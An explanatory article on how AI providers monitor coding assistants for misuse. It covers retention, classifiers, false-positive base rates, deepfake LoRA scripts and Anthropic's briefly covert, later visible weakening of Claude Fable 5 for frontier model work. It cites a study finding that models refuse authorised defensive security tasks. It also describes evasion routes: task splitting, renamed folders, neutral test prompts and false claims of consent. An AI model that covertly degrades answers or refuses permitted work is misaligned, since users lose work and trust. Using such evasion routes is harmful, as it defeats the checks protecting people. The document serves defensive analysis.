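# Telling harmful from legitimate coding work when monitoring AI coding assistants for misuse

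## What misuse monitoring does and why code is hard to judge

An AI coding assistant is a program that helps people write software by means of a large language model, a system that produces text and code in answer to a request. Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones, such as Claude Code from the company Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, accept a task in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps. A few users want help with work that the companies forbid, such as writing malware or breaking into other people's systems, and the companies watch for it. Misuse monitoring means checking the use of a model, during or after the fact, for activity its provider prohibits. It belongs to a wider family of measures, misuse safeguards, which the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines as technical steps that keep users from getting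 harmful information or actions out of a model. (The institute is the British government body that tests AI models.)

Monitoring is harder for code than for many other subjects because attackers and engineers need much the same things. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an article by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Both researchers who want to fix such bugs and hacking groups in the middle of a campaign ask this question. A request is called dual-use when its answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

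### What the provider sees, and what it does not

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs code over many steps on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying the result. If a user types "fix the failing tests", the agent may run the tests, read the error messages, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. It can open any file in the project folder and run any command that the user could type. A session is one continuous piece of this work, including its messages, files and tool calls. Tool calls are the commands and file operations that the model requests.

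Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but the model runs on a server, so every prompt and output crosses the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. The prompts include the file contents and command results the model needs for its next step. A provider therefore sees much more than it would from a chat window, including the surrounding project, the server names in a configuration file, and the error that appeared when the script ran. Files the agent never opens stay on the user's computer. In the web version, the whole project sits on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that logs it, partly to prevent abuse. The provider also holds account data and can follow an account's traffic over time.

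A provider can review past activity only for as long as it keeps the records. By default, OpenAI stores abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are automated systems that label a request, answer or session as allowed or suspect. Anthropic also keeps data from business customers of Claude Code for 30 days as standard. It keeps consumers' data for five years if they let the company train on it and for 30 days if they don't. Both companies offer approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them, but Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for those customers.

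Even the fullest log leaves out facts that often determine whether the work is harmful, such as who owns the target. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a Codex user who said OpenAI banned their account for cyber abuse after they used the agent to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions, or work out how they function from their finished software. Someone who wants to remove advertisements from their own television studies the same software as someone who wants to break into strangers' televisions. The story rests on the user's word, and the outlet found no evidence that removing advertisements had triggered any of the restrictions. But Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that nobody should lose an account simply for reverse-engineering a device, and he called the blocks largely accidental.

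The provider also cannot follow the code once the session is over. A user can copy a script to another machine and run it there months later with other settings. Nor does the provider know why the user wants the code. Users can give a reason, but they can easily lie. Irregular gives the example of a request that opens by claiming to test the writer's own system for bugs, and its *Same Request, Different Outcome* argues that refusal policies should not rest on stated intent at all. Account data are of limited help because the person using a legitimate company's account may be an attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through credentials that attackers had stolen from business customers.

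### Four things that can make coding work harmful

Harm in coding work can come from the code's function, the data or target it works on, the scale at which someone runs it, or the actor (the person or group behind it). A port scanner helps distinguish these sources because its function alone isn't enough to tell whether the work is harmful.

A computer on a network offers its services at numbered ports, usually 443 for web pages and 22 for remote login. A port scanner tries to connect to each port in a range and records which ones answer. An administrator runs it on the company's own machines to find services that somebody left open by mistake, while an intruder runs it on someone else's machines because an open port is a possible way in. The two programs can be identical. The code usually doesn't include the address to scan, which the user types when starting the program, perhaps long after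 the session that produced it. A classifier that looks only at what the code does has to give both scanners the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The difference between harmful and legitimate use lies outside the program. The target may be the user's own server or a stranger's. A scan may cover the forty machines in one office or millions of addresses. The larger scan looks more suspicious, though some researchers survey the whole internet for good reasons. If the user is a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, even knowing the target doesn't help, because the tester scans the same machines an attacker would. The tester has a signed contract, but the provider has never seen it.

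Some code is less neutral. Irregular points out that a program that applies non-standard encryption to large parts of a file system is more likely to be ransomware than a privacy tool, so here the function alone is strong evidence of misuse. By contrast, a script that trains a model on a folder of examples has the same function whatever the folder contains.

The provider often cannot observe the target or actor directly, so it has to rely on circumstantial signals. Irregular lists several, including technical complexity, user history and timing. Undergraduate-level techniques are easy to find elsewhere, so withholding them prevents little, whereas expert techniques matter to a smaller group of people, most of whom work for known organisations and can prove it. A new account that immediately asks for advanced exploitation is more suspicious than one with a long record of defensive research.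 A script that exploits a vulnerability published yesterday threatens every system whose owner has not yet installed the fix, while a script for a years-old flaw threatens far fewer, so a provider could reasonably refuse the first and allow the second. These signals change the odds of misuse but do not settle a case, because legitimate security researchers also open new accounts, and defenders want to test a new vulnerability in the same week that attackers want to use it.

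A harmful user can also hide what the code does by task splitting, which means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The port scanner is easy to split. Irregular describes it as a script that counts through numbers plus some code that connects to a given port, and no sensible policy would refuse to write either.

### Where the checks can sit

A provider can intervene at several points, and each gives it a different view of the work.

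The earliest safeguard is the model's training. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Claude learns to recognise and decline attempts to produce malicious code. When later monitoring finds a problem, the company can adjust the reward models, which score the model's answers during training. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes measures that keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as filtering the training data. That seems a poor fit for most coding misuse, because removing knowledge an intruder needs, such as how to open a network connection, would also make the model much less useful to everyone else.

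Real-time classifiers check the traffic while the user works. Anthropic builds them from Claude models, some specially trained and some only prompted, and can run several at once, each looking for one type of violation. Its best-known design is the Constitutional Classifier, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as a safeguard on both inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains it on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. A real-time check can stop harm before it happens, but it has to work quickly and with little compute across trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It may also have to decide before the part of the session that would reveal the harm. Claude Code's "auto" mode uses a separate classifier to block risky actions by the agent, so that the user need not approve each one. This protects the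 user from the agent's mistakes and is not misuse monitoring.

Later review can consider more of a user's activity, but it cannot prevent what the user has already done. For possible cyber misuse, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and a second pass over the summaries looks for accounts whose activity is worrying only in aggregate. When Anthropic applied the method to its computer-use feature, which lets Claude operate a desktop, human reviewers examined the users it flagged, and Anthropic took enforcement action only if they confirmed the violation. The method is well suited to detecting task splitting because the pieces of a project appear together in the record, even if no single piece is suspicious.

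Misuse monitoring also requires keeping a record of past requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons why checking each request on its own is not enough. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through, and an espionage or extortion campaign can be detected only when a classifier can compare many requests. From June 2026, the company therefore required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform, including for customers who previously had zero retention. Many of those customers, particularly in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

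Both companies have since looked for ways around the conflict. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents a system in which software searches related interactions for patterns while the content stays under the customer's control or encryption keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets the customer store the data and sends flags to the customer's own staff, who then deal with any errors. Anthropic notes that human reviewers still help by clearing false positives, which are legitimate work flagged as misuse. A bank's security team, for example, can look up whether a scan was scheduled, which no outside reviewer could do. The arrangement works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password. It would do little if the customer itself were the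 culprit, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement continue to apply to all traffic, whoever stores it.

The last check is at the account level, where the provider acts on a pattern of violations by one customer rather than on a single answer. It responds by warning the customer or, in severe cases, terminating the account, and it tries to stop people it has removed from signing up again under other names. OpenAI uses similar checks. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists refusal training, real-time classifiers, account-level enforcement and safety identifiers, which are tags that let OpenAI tell apart the individual end users of a business that builds on its models.

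### From allowing to refusing

A provider that suspects a request has more choices than yes and no. Irregular sets out a scale of five:

1. allow
2. allow and monitor, either this kind of request or this user
3. allow after some verification, from a phone number up to a full identity check
4. refuse and monitor
5. refuse

In the second step, the provider makes its decision provisional instead of permanent by giving the user access and judging the pattern of use later, when it knows more. In the third step, the provider replaces its guess about the user with evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic now run verification programmes for security professionals based on this idea.

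Providers also alter the answer without refusing the request. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's message, to steer a reply away from, for example, working malware. A provider can also use fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model. These measures affect innocent developers to very different degrees. Monitoring takes away some of their privacy but none of their time, and fallback gives them a somewhat worse answer. A refusal in the middle of a long task may delay them by an afternoon, and they may lose a job if their account is closed.

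### Why most flags are wrong

Whether each of these responses is reasonable depends on how often flags are correct. For rare kinds of misuse, they are correct much less often than you would expect from a classifier's error rates. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is 0.01%. The provider's classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore catches 95 harmful sessions, misses 5 (the false negatives), and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate sessions. Of the 10,094 flagged sessions, 95 are harmful, so the precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is about 0.9%.

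In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful sessions that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The 95% detection rate applies to a hundred harmful sessions, while the 1% false positive rate applies to nearly a million harmless ones, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. A flag is still informative because it raises the odds that a session is harmful by a factor of 95, but those odds start so low, at 1 to 9,999, that they only reach about 1 to 105.

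A better catch rate hardly changes this. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful sessions, precision would rise only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate does far more:

| False positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |

Even if a classifier wrongly flagged only one legitimate session in ten thousand, about half of its flags would be wrong. Precision also improves when a larger share of the sessions being examined are harmful, so some systems run a first check that takes little compute and pass only the sessions it flags to a more careful one.

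If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, reviewing all the 1% classifier's flags takes about 1,700 hours, or nearly 18 hours for each harmful session found. If the provider instead bans every flagged account without review, it bans about 105 innocent customers for each guilty one, assuming one session per account. The same flags would be good enough for deciding which sessions to store a little longer or to summarise.

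Real classifiers can do better than 1%, at least on some subjects. An early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers increased refusal rates by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. A false positive rate of 0.05% in the invented example would give about 500 wrong flags and a precision of about 16%. But Anthropic developed these classifiers mainly to block questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which rarely come up in most people's work, whereas programmers routinely write code that connects, scans, encrypts and collects. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and when they trigger, a weaker model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change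 AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That limit is a hundred times higher than 0.05%, although the actual rate may be lower and the user gets a weaker model's answer rather than a ban.

The example is also optimistic in assuming that wrong flags are spread evenly. A developer with 200 sessions a year would then have an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 1% rate and an 18% chance at 0.1%, which would be annoying, but everyone would share the burden. In practice the errors should cluster where legitimate work looks most like an attack. Suppose that 20,000 of the million sessions are honest security work and that all 9,999 wrong flags fall on them. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but half of all honest security sessions are flagged and no other legitimate sessions are. Model refusals provide evidence of this kind of concentration.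 *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refuse to help security staff with authorised defensive tasks when the wording resembles that of an attack.

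## Fine-tuning scripts whose harm lies in the data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples to make it better at one thing. Suppose a shop wants pictures of its ceramic mugs on kitchen tables and in gardens without photographing each scene. Its developer asks a coding agent for a script that fine-tunes an image model on thirty photographs of a mug. Someone else has thirty photographs of a former classmate and wants to make sexual images of her without her consent. The shop's script will work unchanged for this person too.

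### How the script works

The script begins by loading a base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. During training, Stable Diffusion learned to remove random noise added to captioned images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

Next, the script reads the training images and their captions. *LoRA overview*, a guide to one set of training scripts, describes a workflow in which the user collects images, writes captions, puts everything in a folder and enters the folder's location in a settings file. The captions often include a trigger, a word that stands for the new subject, as in "a photo of zkmug on a wooden table". After training, the model generates images of that particular mug when a prompt includes "zkmug".

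Retraining the whole base model would take a lot of memory, so most hobbyists use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the model's existing numbers, its weights, as they are and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. If a layer of the model uses a table of weights *W*, the adapted layer uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables, and training changes only these. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so the script trains only 16,000 numbers. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), applied it to language models and reported that it could cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

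The script then adds noise to a training photograph, has the model predict that noise using the caption as a guide, and adjusts *A* and *B* to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it saves the adapter. According to the *LoRA* documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the saved file is a few hundred megabytes, which makes it easy to store and share. Anyone who has the base model can load the adapter alongside it.

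The mug project and the classmate project need to differ only in the folder. The guide's example settings use a placeholder, `/path/to/images`, for the folder's location, which the user fills in. If a coding agent leaves the same placeholder and the user runs the script elsewhere, the provider never sees what the folder contains.

### What people make with these scripts

Adapters that reproduce real people are common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Creators had tagged 80% of them as LoRA. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

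The researchers also examined 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face, judging from names and descriptions whether each was meant to depict a real person. Just over 2,000 were, and 96% of these models depicted women. None of the model pages they examined mentioned the subject's consent.

It is much less certain how many of these models people use for sexual images. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures, so they relied on creators' descriptions of their models. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). They had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags, because Civitai banned suggestive images of real people at the time but did not clearly ban models that could make them if the sample images on the model's page were innocent. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with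 Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined Civitai's images as well as its models and found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and deepfakes, particularly of women.

Civitai also let users pay others to make what they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter, which the buyer could reuse indefinitely, rather than a finished picture. The study identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but they kept appearing, and in May 2025 it extended the ban to the whole site.

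In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made a broader count by searching eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that at least one site's policy prohibits or restricts. By May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which 22,806 were LoRA adapters. Most offered sexual content or copyrighted characters, and only 935 were for depicting real people. The researchers used keyword searches and kept only models openly advertised for a restricted purpose, so the lower figure doesn't mean the number has fallen from 34,439. The creators of sixteen of the real-person models said they had trained them on the subject's own social media posts. Bans by individual sites had limited effect, since about 12% of the harmful models remained available through an archive after their original site had removed them.

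It isn't known whether coding assistants have played any part in this. Hawkins and colleagues mention online tutorials and a video that promises results in 15 minutes, but neither they nor Ghosh and colleagues document the use of a coding assistant. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that build harmful image models into other software. Programmers therefore do work with these models, but the finding doesn't show who or what wrote the code. Someone who wants to train an adapter may not need an assistant, because Hugging Face publishes a complete training script with a guide to adapting it. Refusing to write the script would prevent little harm while it remains free to download, though a coding agent could still save a beginner hours of installing software and fixing errors.

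### How the EU ban treats purpose

From 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, will ban certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It wasn't in the European Commission's original proposal. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations.

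A company may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The ability to generate them does not by itself make a system illegal. A deployer, the AI Act's term for someone who uses a system professionally, breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. Someone who makes them for personal, non-professional use is not a deployer, so other laws, such as national criminal law, would have to apply.

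The ban clearly doesn't affect an adapter trained on mugs. If someone publishes an adapter for making nude images of a named woman, the resulting system seems to have a prohibited purpose. The training script is harder to classify. The new provisions apply to AI systems that generate the material, and a script that trains any adapter on any folder doesn't generate images itself. A coding assistant that writes the script would therefore probably fall outside the ban, although no court has had a chance to decide.

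The second condition matters most for the companies that release base models. During the negotiations, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly reflects this view. It requires safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system and takes open-source release into account when it calls for corrective measures. American and British regulators have concentrated on the removal of images already posted, as ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* explains.

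### What an assistant could notice

A provider could use several signals to tell the two projects apart. No study has measured how well these signals work in coding sessions, so the evidence comes from what people write and upload on model-sharing sites.

| Signal | When the provider can see it | Harmless projects that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | In the user's messages, if the user gives one | Self-portraits, an actor's digital double |
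| File and folder names | When the agent lists the folder or fills in its location | Family albums, professional portraits |
| Captions | When the agent writes or checks them | Adult content made with consent, life drawing |
| Training and sample images | If the agent opens them; samples exist only once training has begun | Swimwear catalogues, medical pictures |
| Upload or payment page | After training, often in another session or never | Any adapter that its creator shares or sells |

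A folder named after a woman shows only that the project probably concerns a person. The user can rename the folder in seconds, and some creators on Civitai already use indirect names, such as the name of a character an actor plays. Captions are more informative. If one caption combines a real person's name with a sexual description, an assistant has good reason to stop and ask about consent.

Finding no such caption is much weaker evidence of innocence. An adapter can learn a face from ordinary holiday photographs, and the base model or a second adapter can supply the nudity later. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for adapters depicting real people, of which 299 were safe for work, judging by their sample images. Some of those buyers may have wanted only such images, but a harmless sample does not limit what they do with the adapter. Trigger words also reveal little. Wang and colleagues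 found that many had little to do with the model's purpose, and that the most common was "1girl".

The test prompt could be more useful than the captions, because it indicates what the user wants the model to produce, whereas captions describe only the training images. Many training scripts can generate sample images at intervals so that the user can check whether training is working. The user writes the test prompts for these images in the settings or the command that starts the script, so a provider can read them even if the agent never opens an image. A careful user can avoid giving anything away by writing a neutral prompt such as "portrait, studio lighting".

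If the agent does open the pictures, automated checks can look for nudity, but they differ on what counts as nudity. Ghosh and colleagues found that Civitai's own ratings and OpenAI's moderation tool classified 77% of requests with images the same way, as safe or unsafe. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers treated Civitai's "R" rating, which includes partial nudity, as safe. Even a perfect nudity detector could not determine whether the person in the picture had agreed to it.

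Users can claim to have consent whether or not they do. In three requests in the same study, the buyer claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, the buyer said the woman was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. All four may have been telling the truth, but Civitai had no way to check. An admission of a harmful purpose is therefore stronger evidence for an assistant than a claim of consent, because people rarely admit to a harmful purpose they do not have.

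A payment page is even less useful as evidence, because requests for sexual content paid $6.00 on average and other requests paid nearly as much, $5.30. A page selling images of a named person would be much stronger evidence, but by the time it appears, the adapter already exists and the coding agent may have finished its work days earlier.

Repeated runs from one account might be more revealing than any single run. Hawkins and colleagues found that one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Someone who trains on one woman after another looks different from a developer who trains on a series of mugs. But a business that sells AI-generated portraits runs the same script for every customer, so even this pattern needs further review. The amount of computing power may help in judging code that trains the largest language models, but it doesn't help here, because training an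 adapter can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The base rate of misuse may be much higher for this task than for coding in general. If it is, a flag on a face-training project would be correct much more often than the invented figures in the previous section suggest. Hawkins and colleagues found that 35% of the Flux adapters they examined on Civitai depicted real people, but a coding assistant's users probably don't resemble Civitai's. The shop, for example, has no reason to publish its mug adapter there. The 35% also covers only models with at least 250 downloads, many of which may never have produced a sexual image.

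The provider knows little at the start, so helping with the general script and checking again when names, captions or test prompts appear seems better than refusing all such work. Refusing at the start would mostly inconvenience people like the mug seller. A later check would affect fewer people, mainly adult performers and their employers, who may have permission and in some cases could show it. The recitals of the European Union's regulation call for systems intended to generate intimate images of real people to come with reliable ways to collect and demonstrate consent, so an honest project of this kind should contain code for consent records. However, a dishonest developer could copy that code and fill the records with false entries. If the check fails, it harms the person depicted, who has no part in the session and may not learn that the adapter exists until the images spread.

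### Face recognition, where deployment decides

With face recognition, even the data may be harmless, and the harm may lie in how the program is used. The program turns a face in a picture into a list of numbers and reports a match if a stored list is close enough. An employer could use this to open an office door when an employee's face matches the photograph on their pass. The employer could also use the same code and photographs, with a camera outside a union meeting, to record who attended.

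EU law also treats the two uses differently. The AI Act classes remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually without their active involvement) as high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, the main duties for such systems begin on 2 December 2027. A system that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, like the one at the office door, is outside that category.

A coding agent might see how many faces the program stores, whether it logs matches and which camera it connects to. But ordinary attendance systems also store hundreds of faces and keep logs. The camera usually appears in the settings as a network address, so the agent can't tell whether it hangs above a door or a street, and the employer can change the address later.

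## Anthropic's limits on frontier LLM development in Claude Fable 5

A student can train a small language model in a few days on one rented processor, and a large company can run much the same program on tens of thousands of processors for three months to produce a model that competes with the best in the world. Anthropic calls work on building the most capable models frontier LLM development. In June 2026, it tried to stop Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, from fully helping with such work. For the first two days, it did not tell the affected users.

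Training a large model is an unusual thing to treat as misuse, because it is generally legal and has no victim comparable to the woman in a deepfake or the owner of a hacked server. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company worries that faster progress by less careful developers could endanger everyone. People therefore disagree about whether Anthropic should block this work and whether a classifier can recognise it.

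### The hidden limits of 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to vetted partners. It also published a system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced the card's paragraph on frontier LLM development, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

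The paragraph gave three examples of the work that Anthropic wanted to limit: building pretraining pipelines, which prepare the text that a model first learns from; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training over many machines; and the design of accelerators, the chips that do the calculations.

When Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model because a request involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), the user saw a notice. For requests involving frontier LLM development, Fable 5 would give a worse answer itself, without notifying the user. Anthropic named three methods it might use to weaken these answers but did not say how much worse they would be.

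Prompt modification can work like the system prompt additions that steer Claude away from writing malware. Here the added instruction might be to keep the reply general, and the user would see the reply but not the instruction.

Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by averaging the activations for thorough answers and for superficial ones and subtracting one average from the other. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the direction, the provider replaces *h* with

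*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets how hard to push. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

A provider could use a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method such as LoRA to train an adapter that makes a model worse at a certain kind of engineering, then load the adapter only for flagged requests.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that early prototypes of a controlled way to weaken the model caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic studies whether its models show signs of distress, and it treated these failures as a possible sign. It found no increase in such signs in the version it launched.

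Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the estimate was right, the false positive rate could not have been much above 0.03% even if every intervention had been a mistake. That is lower than the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers reported for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The effect on those few organisations could still have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, Fable 5 would have weakened its answers to roughly a third of their requests. They were probably heavier users, which would make the share smaller.

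### Protest and a visible fallback

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes opponents of Anthropic's closed approach and people who usually agree with the company about safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

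Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give a reason for each refusal to customers using the API, which connects other companies' software to the model. On 11 June it rewrote the system card to match.

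An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change while the company refined its classifiers. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces capability somewhat. One of Anthropic's tests, which asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model, gives a rough measure of the loss. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, achieved an average speedup of 69.6 times, compared with 32.6 times for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of a stronger predecessor. On such a task, a developer whose request falls back would get slower code, but it would still be much faster than the original.

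### What the safeguard covers now

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the limits apply to a narrow set of tasks in both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as a particular chip allows. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still restrict them.

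The classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An old training script that the agent opens while fixing something else could therefore trigger a block. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and if the flagged material is still there, it may trigger another fallback. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

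Users can also be charged for wrongly flagged requests. If a classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 produces any output, Anthropic charges for the request if it was blocked for biology, distillation or frontier LLM development, but not for cybersecurity. The fallback answer costs extra, minus a credit for reprocessing the conversation. Anthropic charges for these blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says these three categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

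That remark is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no rates with it. It is compatible with the June warning, since false positives could have increased when the safeguard became visible and still been rarer than in cybersecurity. Anthropic also doesn't say on the support page how many users the visible version affects. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, which Anthropic had targeted more narrowly.

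### One training loop at two sizes

Suppose two customers ask a coding agent for a program that trains a language model on several processors. At each step, every processor takes some text, has the model predict each next token, and calculates how to change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to reduce the error. The processors then combine their results over the network and update the parameters. One customer wants to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text, and the other wants to train one with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

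A common approximation for the amount of calculation is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the corrections. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition. The table's rough figures for time, price and memory assume processors that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice and cost $2 an hour to rent, and a training method that needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

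| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 20 trillion |
| Compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Time | 3.5 days on 1 processor | 87 days on 40,000 processors |
| Rent | about $170 | about $170 million |
| Memory for the model during training | 16 gigabytes | 16 terabytes |

The large run needs a million times as much compute, but the code can be nearly the same. In a common design, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × width², where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A model with 16 layers and a width of 2,304 has about 1 billion parameters, and one with 128 layers and a width of 25,600 has about 1 trillion. The number of layers and the width are both set in a settings file. The large model doesn't fit in one processor's memory, so the program has to split it across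 at least 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Freely available training libraries can do this too, and the split is also controlled through the settings.

Scale is the best single sign of frontier development, because a $170 million training run is almost always a serious effort. But the provider sees the numbers in a file, and they don't prove that a run will happen. A maintainer of a training library needs trillion-parameter settings to test whether the library can handle them, and an energy analyst might use the same settings to estimate how much electricity such a run would consume. Small numbers are also weak evidence of a small project, since leading developers test ideas on small models before training a large one. A limit that applied only above some amount of compute would exempt a student's small project, but it would also miss much of the research behind a frontier model.

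Hardware gives similar information. A script that reserves 5,000 machines with eight processors each is very unlikely to belong to a student. But weather services and physics laboratories also use very large clusters, and an AI company may need thousands of processors just to run its models for customers. An even wider range of legitimate users work on unusual chips, such as a start-up whose chip runs image recognition in cameras, or students writing kernels for an experimental processor in a university course.

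The surrounding code may reveal more than the training loop. A coding agent that opens a leading developer's project might find a pretraining pipeline, tools for restarting a run after hundreds of machines have failed, and records of earlier models. But the company's safety researchers work in the same codebase, as do engineers at a cloud provider who help customers keep large clusters running. Someone who copies a well-known laboratory's open-source project for a tutorial will also have some of these files.

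If the customer is a known developer of frontier models, the provider has good reason to look more closely. But most of that company's employees probably work on apps, billing systems and customer support, and blocking them would not slow model development. The provider may also not know of a new company founded to train a very large model. Even among known organisations, the provider would have to decide which ones count as rivals.

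Together, the four signs would separate the two customers fairly reliably. They would work less well for a group of universities training an open model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that run would take 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 4,500 times as much as the small run and about 220 times less than the large one. The group would use a cluster and distributed training code, and it might publish a model that competes with some of Anthropic's cheaper ones. Evidence about the session could not settle whether this is frontier development, because that depends on where Anthropic sets the boundary.

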